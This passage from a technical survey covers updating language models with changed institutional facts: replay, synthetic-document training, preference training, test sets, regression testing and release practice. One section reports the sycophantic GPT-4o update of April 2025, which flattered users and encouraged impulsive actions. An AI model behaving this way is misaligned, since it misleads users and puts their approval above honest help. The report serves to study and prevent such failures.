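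Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured how much replay, or repeated training on older text, a model needs during updates. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a web snapshot from May 2013, then updated it on 113 later snapshots in order, ending in July 2024. In one version, half of each round's text was new and the other half came equally from all earlier snapshots. In another, each round drew equally from every snapshot so far, so new text made up less than 1% of the last round.

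The table compares each version with a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots. The numbers are differences in log perplexity, where lower is better and 0.05 means perplexity was about 5% higher. In every row except the first, the test text dates from around the same time as the latest training snapshot.

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
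| General web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Changed facts in Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Unchanged facts in Wikipedia | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Manual for NumPy, a library from the 1990s | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manual for PyTorch, a library from 2016 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

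Without replay, the model forgot much of the older web. Replay also helped with mathematics and NumPy, where old pages are still useful, but hurt on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where old pages are often out of date or don't cover the subject. It made little difference to the model's knowledge of facts in Wikipedia.

Replaying older documents as half of the training data was the best compromise for general web text. Combined with a learning rate that fell from round to round, it roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute. The retrained models were still better on some subjects, including NumPy.

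Clock rules are probably more like PyTorch than mathematics. Replaying a 2015 travel guide trains the model again on the old rule that Vancouver is eight hours behind UTC in winter. A maintainer could remove such pages from the replayed text or add their dates, and Li and colleagues list both ideas as future work. They also found that a model often became best at predicting a month's Wikipedia facts years after training on that month's snapshot. A model just trained on the latest crawl may therefore not yet have learned a new rule well.

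Some updates may also need less than half replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge, and that replay works better when it covers a wide range of facts. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust the amount of replay during training, adding more from sources the model has started to forget.

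A developer who no longer has the old training text can use text generated by the model instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's own output could replace real training data for this purpose. But that output also contains the model's outdated facts. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a small model on mixtures of current facts and text generated by its predecessor. Once the facts began to change, stale answers increased for every mixture they tried.

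### Writing documents about one fact

A new rule may appear in only a few notices and news stories. Synthetic documents make up for this by restating the rule in news reports, textbook passages, academic papers and other formats.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds a fact it has learned this way. They trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they inserted the facts with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts.

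One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, or for a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the temperature. Models that had been trained on documents containing the fact, or given it in a prompt, usually applied it, while edited models mostly didn't. When another model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, but those trained on documents usually kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on another model.

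*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same firmness with fewer resources by training a model to accept any facts in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts when challenged repeatedly.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the false claims were. Models trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law could still identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Invented events from after the training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge in the model's activations. A change in the law resembles these events, which is encouraging, but the evidence for this group is weaker than it looks. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the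 model tended to prefer the false versions even before this training.

The firmness of trained-in knowledge is also a drawback if a fact is wrong or changes again. If a maintainer had trained a model in June 2026 on the report that Alberta's new clock rule would start on 1 September, the model would have kept giving the wrong date even when challenged. Correcting it would have been much harder than removing a sentence from a prompt.

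A model trained on new documents may still accept outdated facts as correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) replaced an old answer with a new one throughout a model's training text, without marking the old answer as outdated. The model stopped giving the old answer, but when asked whether that answer was correct, it still said yes, as it did for the new one.

*Engram Injection* (2026) reports progress in teaching a model both the old and new values of a changed fact. Its training method rewards the old value for dates before the change and the new value for dates after it. On 100 changed facts, the model preferred the right value 99% of the time for earlier dates and 95% for later ones. The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the values, so the model didn't have to write the answer.

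### Training on questions and answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to produce the right answer to a question. Preference training also gives it an answer to avoid. If the question is who heads the ministry after March 2026, the preferred answer is "Clark", and the rejected one can be outdated ("Brown"), invented ("Davis") or a needless refusal.

A common method, Direct Preference Optimization, minimises this quantity for each pair:

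loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(good)/*p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad)/*p*₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When training starts, both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of "Clark" and halving that of "Brown" reduces the loss to 0.626.

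Further training on new documents can badly damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to make 100 false edits to Llama-3.1-8B, taken from the corrected version of MQuAKE. The model then correctly answered 76% of new questions that depended on the edits, but only 10% of questions whose answers should not have changed. Before the edits, it had answered 54% of those unaffected questions correctly. When the researchers added training questions about unchanged facts, the model scored 77% on the questions that depended on the edits and 52% on the unaffected ones.

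### A test set from the future

Researchers usually have to test updates with either real changes, which may already be in a newer model's training data, or false ones, which can contradict the rest of that data. For example, one edit in MQuAKE moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear whether England can play in the European football championship. When Zheng and colleagues put edits like this in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of related questions correctly.

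Their test set, PARALLELEVENTS, avoids both problems by describing fictional events from 2030 to 2035. It contains 41 linked sets of facts about disasters, elections, sports tournaments, an economic crisis and similar events. Language models drafted the events from the structure of real ones, and people checked them for consistency. For example, each typhoon's severity fits its wind speed, and no two disasters happen in the same place at the same time. The work took about 350 hours.

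The questions ask for a single fact, a chain of linked facts, or a likely consequence, such as what happens to insurance premiums after a disaster. They are a good test of whether a model learns new facts, but a weaker test of whether it replaces old ones, because few of the subjects, unlike Vancouver's clocks, have decades of older text that contradicts the new answer.

### SYNAPSE

SYNAPSE, the training method that Zheng's team developed, combines synthetic documents with preference training:

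1. GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, and a checking step rewrites passages that conflict with the recorded facts.
2. The model trains on the articles by predicting the next word.
3. It then trains on pairs of good and bad answers. The bad ones are outdated, invented or needlessly withheld. In 40% of the pairs the question can't be answered from the facts, and the good answer is to decline.
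4. Finally, it trains on a similar number of general examples, to restore abilities that the earlier steps damaged.

The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly after the researchers added 542 facts. IKE puts retrieved facts in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | All questions | Single fact | Linked facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
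| MEMIT | 9.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| IKE, 32 retrieved facts | 64.2 | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| IKE, all 542 facts | 62.4 | 92.9 | 53.5 | 29.3 |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7 | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
| SYNAPSE with 10 retrieved facts | 79.8 | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

The paper gives SYNAPSE's gain over earlier methods as 14.23 points in its abstract and 14.32 in its introduction. The averages it reports for three models give a gain of 14.29, so the discrepancy is trivial. According to the introduction, SYNAPSE beat MeLLo by that margin, but the numbers fit only a comparison with IKE and ICE, two similar prompt-based methods that are much stronger than MeLLo. The gain also varies widely by model, from about 7 points for OLMo to 10 for Llama and 25 for Gemma.

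Nearly all of Llama's gain comes from the questions about consequences. The prompt-based methods declined to answer 44% of those, and SYNAPSE trains models not to decline needlessly. On single facts, SYNAPSE did worse than IKE, mostly because it got exact numbers wrong. Clock offsets and tax rates are facts of this kind. Adding ten retrieved facts to SYNAPSE's prompt fixed the problem but lowered the score on consequences by about seven points.

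Retrieval methods designed for multi-step questions, such as MeLLo and GWalk, did far worse. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.09% accuracy with them and declined to answer 72.53% of the time. The paper gives two explanations. The methods often failed to find the right facts, and the model declined to answer even when given them. IKE's 64% shows that the problem is with these particular methods, not retrieval in general.

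| Facts added | Hours to generate the text | Hours to train, on two H100 processors | SYNAPSE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 85.6% |
| 542 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 73.7% |
| 1,536 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 72.5% |

The general examples in the last step restored most of the lost performance. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 44.5% to 40.4% after training on the events alone, but only to 43.8% with the general examples. Scores fell most in mathematics, chemistry and computer science. OLMo's score for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 77.1% to 65.9% and didn't recover.

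Zheng's team added all the facts in one batch and didn't test repeated updates. A model would need repeated updates to stay current on institutional facts, since five Canadian governments changed their clock rules in eight months.

### How often developers move the cutoff

Most users depend on the developer to train a newer model. The published cutoffs give a rough idea of how often new models bring newer facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Öncel and colleagues, and Nicolaysen give the dates for the open models, and Anthropic gives those for Claude.

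| Models | Cutoffs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, then Llama 3.1 | September 2022, December 2023 | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1, then Llama 3.2 | December 2023 for both | none |
| Gemma 2, then Gemma 3 | June 2024, August 2024 | 2 months |
| Gemma 3, then Gemma 4 | August 2024, January 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | January 2026, June 2026 | 5 months |

These pairs are too few to establish a typical interval, and a short gap between cutoffs doesn't mean the data is recent. When Nicolaysen tested Gemma 4 in November 2026, its training data was 21 months old. Even Fable 5.1's data ends almost three months before Manitoba announced that its clocks would not change.

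A later cutoff also doesn't guarantee that the model will use the newer fact. Of the 13 Claude models that Phan and Nguyen tested on Vietnam's reform, the four oldest didn't know about it. When a question gave an old address and no date, just two of the other nine, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, named only the new province more than 10% of the time. Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province first and then mentioned the change. A careful reader would notice the change, but a program that takes the first name would miss it.

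Models may still answer from the old map because so much older text describes it, but Phan and Nguyen didn't examine the training data, and Hossain and colleagues tested this explanation only indirectly. Some of these answers may also be reasonable, since an address in an abolished district suggests that the question is about the old map. When the question used a ward's new name, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first at least 85% of the time. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of new names that had also existed before the reform.

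### When to train and when to look up

The best argument for training is that a lookup helps only if something prompts it. If a user asks for a January timetable for a Vancouver school without mentioning the clock rule, the system may not search for it, even though the rule affects whether the children walk to school in the dark. A model that has learned the rule can take it into account, as Slocum's models did with the oven temperature.

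Training can also make a model less likely to be misled by outdated documents it retrieves. Phan and Nguyen's *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that an outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it otherwise gets right. When given old and new passages together, seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that did. The second group also included larger models and other developers' products, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole difference.

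For a single value that an authority can change at short notice, lookup is clearly better. It can use a new rule within minutes, return the exact number, and give the reader a source and a date. If the government reverses its decision, the maintainer corrects one record without retraining the model. Ontario gave 19 days' notice of its clock change. SYNAPSE could produce an updated model in that time, but somebody would still have to test and release it. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval was also nearly perfect on the updates themselves, while the training methods got worse as updates accumulated.

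A large reform calls for both training and a conversion table. Four of the models that knew about Vietnam's new administrative map, including Claude Haiku 5.5, could name the new province for 68–84% of the old wards they were asked about, but could name the new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. They had learned the outline of the reform in training, which is enough to recognise that an address is old, but they would need the official conversion table to rewrite it.

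## Testing and releasing an updated model

An update that corrects one answer can break others, whether the maintainer edits the weights, trains the model further, or changes its prompt or sources. Before release, someone should ask the old and new versions the same questions and review every answer that got worse.

### A release procedure

1. **Record the change.** Note the old and new values, the effective date, the places the change covers and the official document that made it.
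2. **Write questions about each changed fact.** They should cover the new value today, the old value for past dates, the consequences, neighbouring facts that stay the same, and rewordings in several languages.
3. **Run both versions of the whole system**, including its prompt and any search, several times on each question.
4. **Read each answer that got worse**, and decide whether to fix it, accept it or hold the release.
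5. **Release to a few users first**, with the old version ready to return.
6. **Publish a version number and a list of changes.**
7. **Keep asking the questions after release.**

Some steps in testing and releasing an updated model are established practice. OpenAI runs saved tests and small user trials before it releases an update, and has restored an older version when a release went wrong. Google Cloud advises customers who move to a newer Gemini model to test all their mission-critical features.

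Other parts are proposals. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests rerunning a frozen set of test cases whenever the model, the prompt template, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. For institutional facts, the maintainer can freeze the questions but not the answers, because a correctly updated model would be marked wrong against an expired answer. The dated, fact-by-fact questions in step 2 are also a proposal. They are based on research tests such as RippleEdits and TimeConflict, and OpenAI's account of its own release tests doesn't mention anything like them.

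### A test set for a new tax rate

Suppose a country raises its standard rate of value added tax (VAT) from 20% to 22% on 1 July 2026 and leaves the rate on books at 9%. A tester could ask these questions in December 2026.

| What it tests | Question | Right answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | What is the standard VAT rate? | 22% | 20% |
| First day | Which standard rate applied on 1 July 2026? | 22% | 20% |
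| Old value | Which standard rate applied on 30 June 2026? | 20% | 22% |
| Consequence | A repair costs 500 before VAT. What is the bill? | 610 | 600 |
| Consequence | How much of a price of 244 is VAT? | 44 | 40.67 |
| Both values | A shop sold goods for 1,000 before VAT in June 2026 and again in July. How much VAT does it owe? | 420 | 400 or 440 |
| Neighbouring fact | What is the VAT rate on books? | 9% | 11% or 22% |
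| Neighbouring fact | What is the standard rate across the border? | 20% | 22% |
| Rewording | How much VAT does a plumber add to an invoice? | 22% | 20% |
| French | Quel est le taux normal de la TVA ? | 22% | 20% |
| German | Wie hoch ist der normale Mehrwertsteuersatz? | 22% | 20% |
| Pressure | I'm sure VAT is still 20%. Isn't it? | No, 22% since 1 July | Yes |

The question about June and July catches a model that has learned both rates but applies one of them to everything. The country across the border is a hard locality test, as Seattle is for Vancouver, because it used to have the same rate. The last question checks whether the model still accepts the old answer as correct, which *The Future of Facts* found can happen even after a model learns the new one.

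The tester should let the model write freely and read the whole reply, since an edited model may give the right rate and then use the old one in its explanation. If the system can search, the tester should ask the questions with search off, with the official notice in the prompt, and with an old page that gives 20%. The test set should include harder cases, such as a deposit paid in June for goods delivered in July, only if the law settles them. For a new minister, most of the rows stay the same, but the tester should also ask which post Clark holds, because a model edited to name Clark as the minister may still get that question wrong.

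### Answers gained and answers lost

Suppose the tester also has 1,000 general questions, and accuracy on them rises from 80% to 85%. That is a net gain of 50 right answers, but many more than 50 answers may have changed, including some that went from right to wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 90 | 110 | 200 |
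| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The updated model correctly answered 90 questions that the old model got wrong, but it got 40 wrong that the old model had answered correctly. Their number understates the importance of these 40 errors, called negative flips, because people may have built a form or a habit around the old model's correct answers. The two models' accuracy figures alone show only a net gain of 50, which could also come from 50 gains and no losses, or from 200 gains and 150 losses.

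Researchers report the rate either as a share of all questions, here 4%, or as a share of the questions the old version got right, here 5%. Published figures are comparable only when they use the same base.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied how replacing an image classifier can introduce new errors. Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly but disagreed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many, leaving accuracy unchanged.

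Focal distillation reduces negative flips by penalising the new model during training when its output moves away from the old model's, with a larger penalty on images the old model got right. In one experiment, it cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced negative flips to 1.70%, but needed about 15 times as many parameters.

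If the training labels predate the tax change, this method treats "20%" as an answer the old model got right and penalizes the new model for answering differently. A developer would have to correct the labels first.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. Developers often use LoRA to fit a general model to a task, and have to retrain the matrices it adds when the general model changes. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a test of choosing how a passage continues rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. MUSCLE trains the added matrices further, to match the new version's predictions where the model being trained already predicts the next token correctly, and the old version's where it doesn't. This reduced the share of questions that went from right to wrong by 40%, to 6.1%, and raised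 accuracy to 79.5%.

Some of that reduction reflects the higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to miss questions the old model got right. The method helped little when the old model was much weaker than the new one. In updates from Microsoft's Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it cut negative flips by at most about 5% on multiple-choice and mathematics tests.

Most operators rent a model and can't retrain it, so predicting which correct answers an update will turn wrong would be more useful to them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose 3.1 points, but the new model missed 31 of the 1,196 problems the old one had answered correctly. On a broad multiple-choice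 test, accuracy rose 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, some of which must have been lucky guesses.

No signal predicted the losses reliably across tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, which produced a clear gain in only one of three trials. For institutional facts, this fallback could do harm because the old model may rely on a repealed law.

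Some changes in a model's answers after an update are due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen 2,000 questions, ten times each. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it hadn't. The newer Qwen scored 2.8 points higher overall but did worse on law, which anyone using it for legal facts would want to know before switching.

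An operator can also lose right answers without changing the model's weights. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips, which are right answers that become wrong, after the search component is replaced. Teaching a system to decline more often can also lose right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses this for questions about images by letting the system withhold an answer but never change it, and by setting the threshold for withholding according to how many right answers would be lost.

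### How much a clean test proves

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent questions reveal no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 questions, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so a test with no errors puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Independent questions, all answered correctly | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
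|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong answers in a million.

How much a test reveals about the error rate depends heavily on whether its questions are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 facts make 300 questions, but if a model that has learned a fact gets all ten right, the test provides closer to 30 questions' worth of evidence. The twelve VAT questions are best used as a checklist, since even a perfect score would be little evidence about the error rate.

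The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. Three hundred correct answers about tax in English are no evidence about clock rules, or about tax in Vietnamese. If the maintainer fixes the failures and reruns the same questions, a clean result is weaker evidence, because the maintainer has fitted the system to the test. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one.

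*RADE* also proposes a measure of drift, the share of requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This is easy to calculate but would miss the VAT correction, because both versions answer the question and only the number differs. The paper describes this limitation and pairs the measure with a separate check of correctness.

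Comparing two versions also requires enough questions. If the updated model gains 90 correct answers and loses 40, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it gains 9 and loses 4 on a 100-question test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time even if neither version were better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An updated model can pass a set of tests and still behave badly, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

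OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic update reached users. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The results of the saved tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Their response was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because users' ratings had helped train the model. Agreeable answers tend to get good ratings, so a trial based on users' reactions was likely to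 miss sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy, and broaden its saved tests and user trials.
- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even when user trials looked good.
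- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would go first to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The company's account of these commitments can't show how well it has kept them. In a later example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026. They describe a more natural style and the removal of a writing tool called canvas, but list no known weaknesses in the model's answers.

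The case also matters for updates meant only to add newer facts, because developers often release fresh data together with changes to behaviour. If those changes make the model sycophantic, it may agree with a user who insists that VAT is still 20%.

### What developers publish about a new version

The time zone project lets anyone check what changed in each release. When IANA announced release 2026b, it said it was publishing early to give others time to test and reprogram. Developers of hosted language models offer some of the same information and advance notice.

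| Habit | Time zone database | Hosted language models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered releases | A year and a letter; anyone can keep the files | Fixed model names, alongside aliases that move |
| List of changes | Each changed rule, with its date | Features, prices and style, but no list of changed facts |
| Signed files | Checksums and signatures | No files for the user to check |
| Readable differences | Lines added and removed | None; users have to ask test questions |

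Anthropic's model IDs come closest to numbered releases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights and configuration behind an ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. This also applies to IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-5. Some earlier models also have aliases that point to the newest dated version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended specific versions for production because aliases usually moved to a new release within a week. Behaviour can still change under a fixed ID, because Anthropic can change the safety filters, the request routing and the software that selects each token.

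OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November in almost identical words, without indicating which answers might differ. The company recommends other models for production. On 25 September, it fixed an image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and kept their names. It followed good practice by disclosing the fix and advising customers who use images to rerun their tests, but customers couldn't have detected the change from the version name alone.

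Even a request that names a specific model can be answered by a different one. Google (2026) released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and by 8 October was automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator who had tested only Gemini 3.7 Flash could have been using a model they had not tested eight weeks after 3.7 was released, without changing any code.

The notice given before a shutdown varies as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. The notices can be hard to interpret. In *Clarification needed*, a customer asks whether a notice covers only the dated version of GPT-5 mini or also the general name. The customer gives the shutdown date as 10 December 2026, a day earlier than the date on OpenAI's page.

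The same page lists 30 November 2026 as the planned closing date for OpenAI's testing platform. A maintainer should therefore keep the test questions and answers in ordinary files that don't depend on the company whose model is being tested.

Researchers have sought ways to detect unannounced model changes. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens and uses simple statistics to separate real changes from random variation. Only 23% of the services its developers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, supplied these probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't supply them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, for a user without access to its internals. Either method can prompt a maintainer to rerun the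 fact questions, but neither can identify which facts changed.

It is easy to read too much into a small change in test results. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but it could equally have been ordinary variation between runs.

### Monitoring, rollback and the list of facts to watch

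*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixed model versions, a few test cases that reveal changes in characteristic behaviour, and alerts when results in use change significantly. For institutional facts, the daily test cases could cover the newest changes and some closely related facts. One case should have a deliberately wrong official answer, so that people notice if the monitor breaks. The time zone project's failed check went unnoticed.

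Rolling back a model also brings back its old facts. If an update corrected the VAT rate but made the model's replies rude, restoring the previous version would also restore the old rate of 20%. Keeping urgent corrections in the prompt or in a separate record avoids this, because they stay in place when the model is updated or rolled back. This also helps when an authority reverses its decision, as Lebanon's prime minister did.

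A rollback can't correct invoices or letters that people have already sent. The operator should log the model version and time of each answer so that somebody can find the answers that used the wrong rate. It should also check the shutdown date of the version it plans to roll back to.

Someone has to notice the next change in the law, but it is less clear who should. A developer can't know which of a country's fees and deadlines each operator relies on, and the operator usually can't change the weights. Each operator should probably maintain a list of the facts its service depends on, while the developer maintains a shorter public list of widely used facts, with a way for outsiders to report mistakes. This is a proposal, but the time zone project, with its coordinator and open mailing list, has worked in a similar way for decades.

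The operator's list should have one named owner who can read the official documents, and a deputy to cover holidays. In an accounting service, the owner would be a tax specialist, not the engineer who runs the model. The VAT entry would hold the current rate, its effective date, a link to the law, the date of the last check and the date of the next budget, when the rate could change again.
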